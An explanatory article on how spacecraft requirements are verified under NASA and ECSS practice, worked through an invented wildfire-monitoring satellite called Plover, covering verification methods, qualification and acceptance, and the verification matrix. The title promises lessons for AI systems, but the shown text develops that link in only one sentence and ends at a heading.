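# How spacecraft requirements are verified by test, analysis, inspection and demonstration, and what the practice offers for AI systems

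## What verification means for a spacecraft that flies only once

Spacecraft verification means showing that a spacecraft meets its customer's requirements. NASA sets the rules for its own projects. In Europe, the rules come from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations. NASA and ECSS use different terms, sometimes confusingly, but the process is much the same. Engineers write checkable statements of what the spacecraft must do, choose a way to check each one, and keep the evidence.

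Most spacecraft fly once and never return to the workshop, and no chamber on the ground can reproduce weightlessness, vacuum, radiation and unfiltered sunlight together for years. Engineers therefore have to gather most of their evidence about whether a spacecraft will work before it flies. AI developers face a similar problem when they release a system into conditions they could not reproduce in the laboratory.

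### Requirements, and an invented satellite

A requirement is a statement of what a product shall do or be, written so that someone can check compliance. A small invented satellite makes this concrete. Suppose a regional fire service orders one satellite, Plover, to spot wildfires with an infrared camera from an orbit 550 km up, for five years. There is no second unit. Its specification includes these requirements:

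- PLV-1: The satellite's mass at launch shall not exceed 120 kg.
- PLV-2: The solar array shall unfold fully within 60 seconds of the command.
- PLV-3: The satellite shall hold the camera's line of sight within 0.05 degrees of its target for 30 seconds.
- PLV-4: Every external connector shall carry a label with its identification number.
- PLV-5: An operator shall be able to load a new imaging plan during a single pass over the ground station.
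- PLV-6: After losing track of its orientation, the satellite shall turn its solar array to the Sun within 30 minutes, without a command from the ground.
- PLV-7: The satellite shall re-enter the atmosphere within five years of the end of its mission.

NASA's procedural requirements for systems engineering, NPR 7123.1D (2023), reserve the word "shall" for mandatory actions. *Verification* (2018), the European standard numbered ECSS-E-ST-10-02C, follows the same convention throughout. The two documents differ on "may" and "can": NASA uses both to give permission, while ECSS uses "may" for permission and "can" only for description.

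Checkable requirements are harder to write than they look. A first draft from the fire service might have read "the satellite shall take sharp pictures and deliver them quickly", which combines two requirements and gives no measurable limit for either. ECSS's *Verification guidelines* (2010), the handbook that accompanies the standard, recommends that a requirement be single, unambiguous, traceable, uniquely numbered and verifiable by an approved method. *System Verification*, an article by Snoderly and Faisandier in an online reference work on systems engineering, adds that it should be feasible and not prescribe a particular implementation. PLV-2 meets that last criterion because it lets the designer choose between springs and a motor.

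### Meeting the requirements and meeting the need

Verification shows that a product meets its stated requirements, while validation shows that it does what its users need in the environment where they will use it. *Product Verification*, a section of NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook, expresses the difference as two questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Verification goes back to the approved set of requirements, and validation goes back to the concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system.

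Plover could pass verification and fail validation. Suppose it meets all seven requirements, and its orbit takes it over the ground station only twice a day. Its pictures are sharp and its pointing is steady, but the fire crews receive a map of where the fire was nine hours ago. The satellite was built correctly to its requirements, which left out a limit on how old the maps could be.

On paper, European practice has no separate step to catch this, because ECSS does not treat validation of space products as its own process. The rationale is that the requirements should already cover fitness for the intended use, so verifying them also validates the product. This depends almost entirely on ECSS's condition that the customer has placed adequate requirements on the product. If the fire service forgot to specify how old a picture may be on arrival, even a perfect verification programme will not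 reveal the omission. ECSS does allow a separate validation activity where a project wants one, and notes that people who build ground systems commonly run one.

The NASA arrangement requires a second campaign of expensive tests, and NASA suggests combining the two campaigns where analysis supports it. Snoderly and Faisandier describe a verification result as generally binary, whereas a validation result may need a value judgement about whether the outcome is good enough. That may be part of why contracts rely on verification, since a supplier can agree in advance to meet a requirement of 0.05 degrees but can hardly promise that the customer will be satisfied.

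(Engineers also speak of validating a simulation, and there they mean showing that it matches the real system well enough for its use.)

### Why flight hours cannot settle the matter

Commercial aviation also gains confidence from flight experience. The maker of a new airliner flies several prototypes for thousands of hours, inspecting them between flights and changing parts that have worn badly. Once the type enters service, the fleet flies millions of hours in actual use. This exposes faults that certification missed, and the maker corrects them across the fleet.

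A little arithmetic shows why Plover cannot borrow the method. Suppose that some kind of failure happens at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then

$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-\lambda n}.$$

If a system runs for n hours without failure, the highest failure rate that would still produce such a record one time in twenty is about 3/n per hour. For a fleet with a million failure-free hours, this highest plausible rate is about 3 per million hours. Plover's builder might manage a thousand hours in a vacuum chamber, which would give a limit of about 3 per thousand hours. At that rate, a five-year mission of about 44,000 hours would have about 130 failures, so the test would rule out almost nothing of interest. To bring the highest plausible chance of a failure during the mission below 10%, the builder would need about 140 years of failure-free running.

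Spacecraft engineers get round this by testing under harsher conditions instead of for longer. If they predict that a component will reach 45 °C at worst, they might test it at 55 °C. Passing once at the higher temperature is good evidence that the part will survive years at the lower one, assuming that heat is what would break it and that more heat is worse. The engineers rely on that assumption in place of the airliner's millions of hours. It is only as good as their list of things that can go wrong, because a temperature margin doesn't protect against faults unrelated to temperature.

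The contrast with aviation is getting weaker for some spacecraft. Operators now launch some satellites in long production runs, and some capsules and rocket stages return to Earth. The November 2025 revision of ECSS's top-level document added a branch of standards for industrialization, production and maintenance, with the stated aim of supporting series production (ECSS, 2025). A builder on the hundredth unit of a series has something like a fleet record, but a builder of one Plover, or of one probe to Saturn, has only the ground campaign and whatever the suppliers know about their parts.

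### Qualification, acceptance and certification

Qualification shows once, mainly by testing with margin, that a design works in its expected environment. NASA describes it as a subset of the verification programme, run at the extremes of the environment and not repeated for further units unless the design changes. Acceptance is a narrower check, made on every unit built, that the unit conforms to the qualified design and has no workmanship defects.

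Suppose the supplier of the reaction wheels that turn Plover builds forty of one design. It shakes and heats one wheel, which will never fly, well beyond what any launch or orbit should impose, to show that the design has margin. It shakes each of the others more gently, enough to expose a loose screw or a cracked solder joint without using up the wheel's life.

ECSS sorts products into four categories by their history, which determines how much qualification they need. An unmodified product needs no new qualification programme if the same manufacturer builds it by the same processes and has already tested it at least as severely as the new project requires. An unmodified product with a milder or different test history needs a partial programme, called a delta qualification. A modified product needs either a partial or a full programme, decided case by case, and a new design always needs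 a full one.

This division doesn't work for the complete satellite, because the fire service has paid for only one Plover and there is no spare to use up in testing. The usual answer is the protoflight approach, in which engineers test the flight unit itself at qualification levels, typically for a shorter time to limit wear. The same tests must then show both that the design has margin and that this unit has no defects. This approach is cheaper, but it means launching hardware that has been deliberately overstressed.

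Certification is an audit that doesn't repeat the measurements. In NASA's account, the certifying authority receives the evidence from verification and other work, and indicates on that basis that the design is fit for flight. ECSS has no stage called certification. Its closest equivalent is a Verification Control Board, drawn from customer and supplier, which monitors verification and judges when it is complete. The customer then gives final confirmation, which is the basis for what ECSS calls contractual acceptance. In European documents, "acceptance" can therefore mean either a check on workmanship or the point when the customer takes the product.

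### Phases, reviews and stages

Both NASA and ECSS divide a project into lettered phases and hold formal reviews at which the team must show its evidence. The European phases, in order, and the verification work ECSS expects in each are roughly as follows.

| Phase | Verification work | Main reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A: feasibility | Planning starts, partly to find out whether each requirement is checkable at all | Preliminary requirements review |
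| B: preliminary design | First issue of the verification control document; draft planning covers every product and requirement by the end of the phase | System requirements review, preliminary design review |
| C: detailed design | Planning is complete by the end of the phase; analyses and design checks begin | Critical design review |
| D: build and test | Most of the verification work | Qualification review, acceptance review |
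| E: launch and operation | Final checks, then commissioning in orbit | Flight readiness review, launch readiness review, commissioning result review |

Phase F covers disposal. NASA letters its phases in nearly the same way, but it counts the launch in phase D, while ECSS counts it in phase E. Anyone reading both can easily confuse the abbreviations, because PRR means preliminary requirements review in Europe and production readiness review at NASA.

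The work in the table begins early because problems found late leave the team with fewer good choices. If Plover's team discovers in phase D that no available facility can measure a pointing error of 0.05 degrees, it must build a facility, rely on calculation, or ask the customer for permission to miss the requirement. In phase A, the team could have changed the design or the required accuracy. NASA recently tightened its own rule on this. The previous edition of its procedural requirements called for the results of verification and validation but didn't set a deadline for the plan. NASA now requires a baselined plan, meaning one under formal change control, at the preliminary design review.

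Besides dividing a project into phases by time, ECSS divides verification into five stages by the kind of claim each supports. In the qualification stage, Plover's team shows that the array hinges work with margin at the hot and cold extremes. In the acceptance stage, it shows that the satellite on the stand weighs under 120 kg and has no defects from assembly. In the pre-launch stage, after the truck journey, the team confirms that the satellite is in the right configuration for launch and will function as planned through its first hours. These three stages must be complete before launch. The in-orbit stage, which includes commissioning, exposes the satellite to conditions that could not be supplied on the ground, but ECSS does not let a project rely on this stage alone. The post-landing stage applies to craft that return to Earth. For a craft due to fly again, it covers health checks in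 storage, performance after repair and readiness for reuse. Plover skips this stage because it will burn up.

### Which documents bind a project

The European standards body ECSS states that its documents have no legal standing until the parties invoke them in a business agreement, usually a contract. In a process ECSS calls tailoring, the customer chooses the standards and, where one applies only in part, marks each of its requirements as applicable, applicable with changes, or not applicable. The supplier then submits a statement of compliance with the resulting requirements.

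NASA employees must comply with NPR 7123.1D. Outside the agency, the document works much like the European standards, applying to contractors, grant recipients and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (which a contractor runs for NASA) only as far as their contracts specify. A NASA project that wants relief from a requirement must obtain a waiver or deviation through the Engineering Technical Authority, a line of engineers with some independence from project management, and record the reasoning and the risk. It doesn't need a waiver to choose how to carry out a requirement. NASA's centres can add their own rules, as the Marshall Space Flight Center does with a mandatory version of the same document (MSFC, 2022).

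Handbooks give advice, and the NASA Systems Engineering Handbook supplements NPR 7123.1D in this way. NASA also separates advice from requirements for computer models. NASA (2026), a handbook that the agency's chief engineer approved in February 2026, offers methods for satisfying a standard that states only what projects must accomplish. ECSS allows a customer to transform a handbook into a normative document, but it also says that the verification handbook contains no requirements and therefore cannot be made applicable. A customer who wanted to make that handbook's advice binding would presumably have to rewrite it as "shall" statements first.

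It also matters which edition of a standard or handbook is used. NASA's directives list showed NPR 7123.1D in force in April 2026, with an expiry date in July 2028, and ECSS's *Active Standards* still listed the 2018 revision of the verification standard in June 2026. The European handbook dates from 2010, so it explains the edition before the 2018 revision. It quotes, as requirements of the standard, that "All safety critical functions shall be verified by test" and that software verification shall include testing on the target hardware. ECSS deleted both lines from the verification standard in 2018. If the fire service wants either rule for Plover, it should not rely on that standard and would do well to write the rule into the contract.

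## Choosing among test, analysis, inspection and demonstration

Plover's requirements can all be checked, but no single method works for all of them. A scale can measure the satellite's mass, but no instrument on the ground can show when it will re-enter the atmosphere. NASA and ECSS each define four methods of checking, but only three names appear on both lists.

### NASA's four methods

NASA defines a test as the use of a product to obtain detailed data, which either verify its performance directly or support further analysis. Besides the flight unit, NASA allows tests on prototypes and on breadboards, which are rough laboratory builds that show a function without the final shape or parts. Tests run under controlled conditions, take more resources than the other methods, and give data only at discrete points. For example, running a satellite in a chamber at -20 °C and +50 °C gives measurements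 at only those two temperatures, but the satellite will spend nearly all its life at temperatures in between.

Analysis predicts compliance from calculated data or data on lower-level parts. Teams generally use it when no prototype or finished article exists. It includes mathematical models, simulations and similarity, which means arguing from an earlier product that has already passed. The verification chapter of NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* defines analysis in terms of suitability "to stakeholder expectations", which sounds like validation. The handbook's glossary instead refers to compliance with requirements, which is the right criterion for verification.

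Inspection is the visual examination of a finished product. NASA's example is a safety pin that must carry a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight" in black letters. NASA also counts examining drawings, documents and other records as inspection.

Demonstration shows that a product meets a requirement by using it, without collecting detailed data. To verify that every cockpit control is within the pilot's reach, for example, a pilot can go through the tasks of a flight in a mock-up. NASA also counts as demonstration a test pilot flying an aircraft once at its limits, which nobody would expect of an ordinary pilot.

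A test differs from a demonstration in how much the team records. If people simply watch Plover's solar array unfold in a clean room, that is a demonstration, and the array passes whether it moved freely or nearly jammed. Timing the deployment and measuring the force on the hinge would make it a test, and the team would learn how close the array came to failing.

### Where the European list differs

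ECSS lists test, analysis, review of design and inspection as its four verification methods, as did the first issue of the standard, ECSS (1998). ECSS and NASA differ mostly in how they classify verification activities.

| What the team does | NASA's name | ECSS's name |
|---|---|---|
| Operates the product and measures the result | Test | Test |
| Has someone use the product and watches whether it works | Demonstration | Test |
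| Calculates or simulates | Analysis | Analysis |
| Compares with an already qualified product | Analysis | Analysis |
| Reads approved drawings and reports | Inspection | Review of design |
| Looks at the finished product | Inspection | Inspection |

Review of design means using approved records that "unambiguously show that the requirement is met". If Plover must have two independent heaters on its battery, the approved circuit diagram can show that it does. ECSS reserves inspection for the visual determination of physical characteristics, although its examples include checking source code against coding standards.

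Drawings are worth distinguishing from the built object because they provide evidence about the design, while the object provides it about one unit. ECSS allows test and inspection at every stage of verification, but limits analysis and review of design to the qualification and in-orbit stages. This is presumably because acceptance looks for defects in the individual unit, and calculations from the drawings can't reveal a defect such as a cracked solder joint.

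ECSS also ranks its methods by the confidence they generally give, with test first, followed by analysis, review of design and inspection. NASA's definitions do not include such a ranking. The accompanying ECSS handbook explains that test usually gives higher confidence in a product's performance and design, and that analysis replaces or complements a test when the team cannot run a representative one. This is sound advice for claims about performance, but inspection is the better method for a painted label, because looking at the label settles the matter. Review of design relies on documents, yet it outranks inspection, which examines the product itself. This may be because the approved records can include reports of tests on lower-level parts, whereas an inspector sees only surfaces.

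Engineers outside these two systems use the words more loosely. According to *System Verification: Proving the Design Solution Satisfies the Requirements*, an engineering book, some engineers use "test" for all the methods, and the American military standard MIL-STD-961E treats them all as examples of inspection. So a subcontractor who reports having "inspected" a bracket may have shaken it on a vibration table or only glanced at it. The fire service should put the definitions in Plover's contract.

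### Steps for choosing a method

NASA and ECSS both give considerations to weigh when choosing. Put in a working order, they come to roughly this:

1. Read what the requirement claims. A claim about a visible feature calls for looking at it, and a claim that a person can perform a task calls for watching someone try. A claim about a quantity under stated conditions calls for measurement. Claims about years of life, or about conditions that nobody can create on the ground, call for at least some calculation.
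2. Find out whether anyone can measure it. NASA's checklist for requirements asks whether a means of measurement exists, and whether the team can check the requirement at the level of the system where it is stated. The instrument also has to be good enough. A rig that is itself uncertain by 0.05 degrees cannot verify Plover's pointing.
3. See what article exists, and when. In preliminary design there may be only a breadboard and a computer model. ECSS advises verifying critical requirements, such as those that depend on new technology, as early as possible and at the lowest suitable level.
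4. Estimate what a wrong answer would cost. A wrong answer about a connector label costs somebody an annoying afternoon, but a wrong answer about the solar array can cost the mission. NASA notes that risk assessments often uncover new concerns, which the team can reduce by adding checks.
5. Count what the check costs, including the harm it may do. ECSS wants a method that endangers neither people, flight hardware nor facilities. It also warns against over-testing, because a part may go through tests on its own, then inside its box, then inside the subsystem, and then again in the complete satellite.

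The two bodies put different weight on the last two steps. Under the ECSS handbook, engineers choose between methods that give the same confidence by comparing the effort required. NASA leaves more to the judgment of the project manager and systems engineer, who decide which risks are acceptable given the cost and schedule. Its example is a choice between testing a model and determining the model's characteristics by a less costly but less revealing analysis.

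The choice of method also depends on margin. In *When to use the design verification methods*, a University of Hawaii textbook chapter, the designer starts by asking what level of testing would give enough confidence that the spacecraft will work in space. The chapter's example is a structure that calculation shows to be ten times stronger than necessary, for which a simple inspection of the built part is enough. This is reasonable if the calculation used the right loads. A 30% error in the load would hardly matter with a margin of ten, but it could break a part with a margin of 1.25.

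Skipping a strength test saves the cost of the test but can add mass to every launch. NASA (2014) set requirements for CubeSats, which are small satellites built up from 10 cm cubes, and for the dispensers that release them from a rocket. If a builder verifies a dispenser's strength by analysis only, the analysis must show that it can carry twice the worst expected load without breaking. If the builder tests the structure, the required factor drops from 2 to 1.25. For a simple rod in tension whose breaking strength sets its size, the untested version needs a 60% larger cross-section.

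### Wording that defeats every method

These steps assume a requirement that makes a definite claim. Suppose the fire service had written this one instead:

> The electronics shall be sufficiently robust against radiation.

Plover's team could try all four methods. In a test, a technician exposes a circuit board to a gamma-ray source but cannot know when to stop. An analyst calculates that the electronics will absorb 50 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation dose) over five years but has no limit to compare it with. An inspector finds that the aluminium cover is 3 mm thick, but nobody has stated how thick it should be. In a demonstration, the board works perfectly after an arbitrary exposure. All these results could be true, and the supplier and the customer could still disagree in good faith about whether the satellite complies.

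NASA has a list of unverifiable words that includes "adequate", "sufficient", "robust", "fast", "easy" and "user-friendly", along with other words ending in "ly" or "ize". The sentence above contains two offenders. A usable version would be:

- PLV-8: Each electronic unit shall meet its performance specification after absorbing a total radiation dose of 100 gray.

The figure is twice the predicted dose, so the customer can now see the margin and dispute it. The new requirement also covers less than the vague one seemed to. A single energetic particle can flip a stored bit or cause a short circuit without adding much to the total dose. These effects need a separate requirement because, under NASA's checklist, each statement should contain only one thought.

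Real specifications also contain such words. NASA's CubeSat document requires dispensers to release satellites "at a velocity sufficient to prevent re-contact" with the main mission's hardware. On its own, that is no better than the radiation sentence. But a few lines later NASA requires a separation analysis for the specific launch vehicle. The analyst must calculate the expected push that each release gives the vehicle and its 3-sigma spread (about 99.7% of cases, if the errors follow a normal distribution), allowing for uncertainty in the release mechanism and in the CubeSat's mass. The analysis must also confirm that the CubeSats stay inside a cone of directions specified by the launch vehicle's contractor, which is a yes-or-no question.

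### Why one method is often not enough

A test gives measurements at a few points, but most requirements cover a whole range. ECSS therefore recommends analysis where ground tests cannot reproduce flight conditions accurately, or where testing every flight condition would cost too much. Analysis in turn depends on measured values.

The ECSS handbook gives the example of a thermal requirement verified by both test and analysis. The team first uses a computer model to predict the satellite's temperatures in a vacuum chamber. It then runs a thermal balance test, holding the satellite in the chamber under fixed heating until the temperatures settle. The team adjusts the model to match the measurements and uses it to predict temperatures in flight. It needs the model because the chamber doesn't reproduce the whole orbit, but it would have little reason to trust the model without the chamber measurements.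 Because the evidence comes from two methods, ECSS asks for a verification report that combines the test and analysis reports and gives one judgement on the requirement.

Even a requirement that seems to be verified by test alone may depend on a calculation. NASA's CubeSat document takes the highest temperature expected for a dispenser from a simulation and adds 11 °C for uncertainty. The qualification test adds another 10 °C, so if the simulation gives 55 °C, the chamber runs at 76 °C. If the simulation missed a heat source and the dispenser actually reaches 80 °C on the rocket, it can pass the test and still fail in use.

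Engineers should generally verify structures by both analysis and a strength test as well, according to a NASA standard quoted in University of Hawaii's *Structural analysis*, another chapter of the same textbook. Analysis alone may be permissible, but only for metallic structures. The strength test applies a few loads to one article, and the analysis covers the many load combinations that engineers don't test.

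### Eight requirements for Plover

Even very small satellites need a mixture of methods. In NASA's *CubeSat 101*, a guide for first-time builders, the papers for flight certification include a mass properties report, dimensional verifications, a venting analysis and test reports. Plover's team would end up with a similar pile. Besides PLV-8, its specification needs a requirement for the length of the mission:

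- PLV-9: The satellite shall continue to meet its requirements for five years in orbit.

The team can verify PLV-1, the 120 kg mass limit, by weighing the finished satellite. The mass budget, a spreadsheet that adds up the predicted masses of the parts, is a useful analysis during design, but it isn't enough to verify the limit because it tends to leave out glue, cable ties and brackets added in the last month. A reading of 119.9 kg doesn't show compliance if the scale may be wrong by 0.2 kg. It isn't clear whether weighing is a test or an inspection. *Systems engineering overview*, a guide from a university satellite laboratory, puts measurements of mass and dimensions under inspection, but ECSS describes inspection as "visual determination", which fits a scale badly. The choice mainly affects which report the team writes.

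To verify PLV-4, which covers the identification numbers on the connectors, an inspector reads each label on the finished satellite. Checking the drawings would be quicker, and NASA's definition of inspection seems to allow it, but it would not reveal whether a technician had swapped the labels on two neighbouring connectors. Under ECSS, the team could use review of design to show that the design includes the labels, but it would still need an inspection to accept the unit.

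The solar array in PLV-2 has to unfold within 60 seconds. Demonstrating this on a bench at room temperature would teach the team very little. Cold thickens grease and shrinks metal parts by different amounts, so the hinges may be much stiffer in orbit. ECSS defines a test as measurement under representative simulated environments. For this requirement, that means a vacuum chamber at the hot and cold extremes, with a rig to support the weight that the array will not have in orbit. The team should measure the hinge force as well as the time, then inspect the hinges, because a mechanism can work once while damaging itself. ESA (2016) made inspection after testing applicable to mechanisms when it updated its tailored version of the ECSS standards for CubeSat projects.

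PLV-5, which requires that an operator can load a new imaging plan during a single pass, is well suited to demonstration. A trained operator sits at the real ground software and loads a plan into the satellite over a simulated radio link. Calculating the transfer time is not enough. A plan of 1 megabyte takes about two minutes over a link of 64 kilobits per second, and a pass lasts perhaps eight, but the calculation leaves out logging in, picking the wrong file and waiting for the satellite to confirm. NASA advises that the people in such a check should match the real users in skills, knowledge and training, so the operator should not be the person who wrote the software, who would be closer to NASA's test pilot.

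The wording of PLV-5 would also be a problem under NASA's checklist, because sentences that begin "The operator shall" almost always describe operations instead of stating a requirement on the product. The team could rewrite it so that the satellite "shall accept a 1-megabyte plan within six minutes of first contact", which an ordinary test could verify. But that would leave out the operator, who is the most likely cause of delay, so it may be better to keep the clumsier version.

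Pointing, PLV-3, is the hardest of the eight. The satellite must hold the camera within 0.05 degrees of its target, and the team needs analysis fed by several tests. Suppose the error has four independent sources: 0.020 degrees from the star tracker, which works out orientation from images of stars; 0.015 from vibration of the reaction wheels; 0.030 from the structure bending as sunlight warms one side; and 0.010 from the control software. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

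$$\sqrt{0.020^2 + 0.015^2 + 0.030^2 + 0.010^2} \approx 0.040$$

Plover passes with 0.010 degrees to spare. If the bending is 0.045 degrees, the total is about 0.052 and Plover fails, so the bending is the most important number to measure accurately. The formula also assumes that the four errors are independent. If they could all add in the same direction, the total would be 0.075 degrees.

A single test is the wrong way to verify this requirement. The team could float the satellite on an air bearing, a platform that turns almost without friction on a thin film of air, and watch it track a lamp across the laboratory. This is a good way to find mistakes in the control software, but the whole laboratory is at 20 °C, so the largest error in the budget would not appear.

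For the radiation dose in PLV-8, the team needs an analysis to predict how much radiation reaches each unit through the surrounding metal, and then a test of sample parts at a gamma-ray source. The test uses up the samples, so the team cannot run it on the flight electronics. A datasheet that describes a chip as "radiation tolerant" cannot replace the test, because it may not give a dose. Even if it does, the figure may come from an earlier production batch, and chips from different batches can tolerate quite different doses.

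PLV-9 requires five years of life, which the team needs to break down by the parts that wear out. At 550 km Plover circles the Earth about 15 times a day, so its battery may charge and discharge about 27,000 times, and the team can test this by cycling sample cells on the ground. The reaction wheel supplier can run a spare wheel continuously from two years before launch, and an analysis can then extend the measured friction trend to the remaining three years. For parts that move only a few times, the usual approach is to test more movements than the mission needs, and the 2016 ESA update applied such life-test factors to CubeSat mechanisms too.

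Running the whole satellite in a vacuum chamber for a month is worthwhile because it exposes loose connections and software faults, but a month without failures is almost no evidence that the satellite will last five years.

PLV-7, which requires re-entry within five years of the end of the mission, can be verified only by analysis. The result depends on the satellite's mass (measured for PLV-1), the area it presents to the thin upper atmosphere, and solar activity, which expands that atmosphere. ECSS asks that an analysis cover the worst case as well as the expected one. The worst case here is a quiet Sun and slow decay. ECSS doesn't accept verification that relies on flight alone, and for Plover a flight result could come ten years after launch, too late to act on. If the analysis gives a worst case of seven years while Plover is still being designed, the team can choose a lower orbit or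 add a sail to increase drag.

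## Building the verification matrix and closing each requirement

After choosing a method for each requirement, Plover's team has to keep track of them all for several years, while staff leave, suppliers send in reports and the design changes. The usual tool is a verification matrix, a table with one row for each requirement. At first a row contains only a plan, and the team adds evidence as it comes in. The customer and supplier close the row when they formally agree that the evidence shows the satellite meets the requirement. The tool dates back at least to the 1995 *NASA Systems Engineering Handbook* (Shishko, 1995), which includes an example in an appendix.

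### What the columns hold

In the current handbook, NASA recommends that a matrix contain only "shall" requirements, each with a unique identifier and the name of the document it comes from. The identifier should never change, because if the team renumbers its requirements after a design review, an old test report that cites PLV-5 may appear to verify a different requirement.

ECSS specifies the columns more fully. In Europe the matrix is part of the verification control document, which has ten items for each requirement:

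| Item | What the team enters |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The requirement's number |
| Text | The full wording |
| Traceability | Links to related requirements above and below |
| Levels and stages | Where in the build, and in which verification stage, the check happens |
| Methods | Test, analysis, review of design or inspection |
| Planning | The relevant section of the verification plan, and later the test specification |
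| Evidence | Reports, waivers, nonconformance reports, the customer's close-out records |
| Compliance | Yes, no or partial |
| Close-out | Open or closed |
| Reason | Why the row is open or closed |

The first issue of the document, which the customer approves, stops at the planning item because there is no evidence yet.

The matrix needs separate columns for compliance and close-out. An analysis may show that Plover meets PLV-7, the re-entry requirement, but the row stays open while the customer checks the calculation. A row can also be closed when the satellite doesn't comply, provided the customer has granted a waiver (documented permission not to meet the requirement).

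The ECSS list has no column for the pass criterion, which goes in the test specification, but it's worth adding one. NASA's checklist for good requirements includes whether the team can state the criteria for verification, and trying to fill in that column while the requirement is still a draft is a quick way to find out.

How elaborate the matrix should be depends on the project. NASA makes it an appendix to the verification and validation plan. On a large project, the appendix may refer to a requirements-tracking application, while a small project can include the completed matrix in the plan. ECSS requires a computer database, which the supplier delivers to the customer in an agreed electronic form. According to the ECSS handbook, a database should save repetitive work and reduce errors. For one small satellite, a carefully kept spreadsheet would probably provide most of these benefits.

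A product built in series needs more than one record. The supplier of Plover's reaction wheels, for example, needs one set of qualification entries for the design and a separate acceptance document for each wheel it delivers.

### Five rows for Plover

A month before the satellite leaves for the launch site, five rows of the matrix might look like this. The requirements are shortened here, but the real matrix would give their full text.

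| Requirement | Traces to | Level; stage | Method | Plan | Evidence | Complies | Close-out and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLV-1: mass at most 120 kg | Launch contract | Satellite; acceptance | Test (weighing) | 4.1 | Test report 31: 118.6 kg | Yes | Closed at board meeting 9 |
| PLV-2: array unfolds within 60 s | Battery capacity | Solar array; qualification and acceptance | Test, inspection | 4.2 | Test report 12, inspection report 5, nonconformance report 7, verification report 3 | Yes | Closed at board meeting 6 |
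| PLV-3: pointing within 0.05° | Image sharpness | Satellite; qualification | Analysis, test | 4.3 | Analysis report 14 (draft) | Partial | Open: analysis does not yet use the measured bending |
| PLV-5: operator loads plan in one pass | Same-day tasking | Satellite and ground station; qualification | Test (demonstration) | 4.5 | None | – | Open: final ground software not delivered |
| PLV-7: re-entry within five years | Operating licence | Satellite; qualification | Analysis | 4.7 | Analysis report 9: worst case 4.6 years | Yes | Open: customer has not approved the analysis |

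The last column is the most useful to a manager. Of the three open rows, one needs a signature, another needs a delivery from a software team, and the third needs engineering work that could still fail. PLV-2 has the most evidence attached because it caused the most trouble.

### One requirement from entry to closure

PLV-2, the limit on how long the solar array takes to unfold, enters the matrix in the preliminary design phase. The verification plan schedules its test and inspection. From the plan, engineers write a test specification, which sets out the configuration, equipment and success criteria, and then a step-by-step procedure. ECSS also calls for written rules for analyses, inspections and reviews of design before anyone starts them. Without such rules, people can easily adjust the criterion to suit the result.

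Plover's specification calls for six unfoldings in a vacuum chamber, three at +60 °C and three at −70 °C. Each must finish within 60 seconds of the command. After a test readiness review, the technicians run the tests. The hot runs take 41 to 43 seconds, but the cold runs take 55, 57 and 66 seconds.

The array has to unfold in time on its only deployment in flight, so the 59.3-second average of the three cold runs isn't enough to meet the requirement. The team therefore raises a nonconformance report, as ECSS requires whenever verification reveals a failure to conform, and a Nonconformance Review Board decides on the repair. The engineers find that a cable stiffens in the cold and drags on a hinge. They reroute it and repeat all six runs, since the repair has changed the hardware that passed the hot ones. The slowest run now takes 52 seconds, and an inspector finds no wear on the hinges.

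The test report gives the dates, the procedure as the technicians ran it, every deviation and failure, and a comparison of the results with the requirement. It should include the 66-second run. An inspection report covers the hinges, and a verification report brings the two together. On a project as small as Plover, the customer may let the supplier reduce this paperwork. For example, the ECSS handbook allows a test specification to include a simple procedure, and the control document to include the verification report where a requirement has only one verification method.

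The evidence then goes to the Verification Control Board. Under the 2018 revision of the ECSS standard, the supplier sets up this board and invites the customer to take part. Its members must include engineering and quality assurance representatives, and the quality assurance representative chairs it when it deals with qualification. The 2010 handbook noted that the standard at the time did not specify members beyond the customer and supplier, and only recommended including experts and quality assurance staff.

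Quality assurance presumably chairs the meeting so that the engineers who designed the array don't run the review of their own work. The standard leaves open details that affect how well this works, such as whether the chair comes from the supplier or the customer. A chair from the supplier may not be very independent if they report to the manager whose schedule depends on closing the requirement.

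At the meeting, the supplier presents its evidence and asks the customer to agree. Verification as a whole is complete only when the board has confirmed that the documented evidence is in the control document, that the requirements have passed verification, and that the supplier has met the associated objectives. The board's conclusions then go to the customer's contractual authority for approval, so a fire service engineer's agreement at the meeting does not commit the fire service.

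Once the approval arrives, the team marks PLV-2 as compliant and closed, with a reference to the board meeting. The 2009 edition of the standard gave the supplier one week to update the database after a report was approved. Since 2018, the supplier and customer have agreed on their own deadline in the verification plan. Plover's customer might want to keep the one-week deadline, because a matrix that is two months out of date is not much use for making decisions.

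### What reopens a closed requirement

Closure applies to a particular piece of hardware in a particular condition. ECSS lists the events after which the supplier must determine, and agree with the customer, how much to verify again:

- a failure and repair, as the Nonconformance Review Board decides;
- unplanned disassembly, or disconnection of parts that were already joined;
- refurbishment, maintenance or a change of design;
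- a change to the requirement after its first verification;
- storage for longer than the product's qualified storage time;
- flight use of qualification hardware.

The 2009 edition used only the phrase "long duration storage", which left people to argue about what counted as long until the current wording gave a number. The last item on the list would apply if, for example, a flight wheel broke a week before shipping and the supplier wanted to replace it with the overstressed qualification wheel.

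Until the supplier has repeated the agreed work and the customer has accepted the result, the matrix must show each affected requirement as open. Suppose that, after the board has closed PLV-1 and PLV-2, a routine check finds a fault in the camera's power unit. The unit sits behind the solar array, so technicians have to take the array off to replace it. The work affects the rows in different ways:

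- PLV-2 reopens because the technicians have disturbed the hinges and their cables. The supplier proposes one unfolding at room temperature. The fire service points out that the earlier fault appeared only in the cold, and they agree on one cold run and a new inspection.
- PLV-1 reopens because the new unit is 0.3 kg heavier. The mass should now be 118.9 kg, but weighing the satellite again takes an hour and also catches any bracket that somebody forgot to put back.
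- PLV-7 needs only a short note. For a satellite of the same shape, the time to re-enter is roughly proportional to its mass, so an extra 0.3 kg adds about four days to the worst case of 4.6 years.

This flexibility saves a great deal of money. It also means the supplier, who on many contracts pays for the repeated tests, is the first to propose how many to run.

Changes in requirements can cause much more work than a faulty power unit. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) audited Block 1B of the Space Launch System, a version of NASA's Moon rocket with a new upper stage, intended to raise the cargo it could deliver to the Moon from 27 to 38 tonnes. Development had begun in 2014, and the auditors named changing technical requirements among the difficulties it had faced. After each change on any such programme, engineers have to go back through the matrix and use the traceability column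 to find the closed rows that depended on the old wording.

### Reading a closure count

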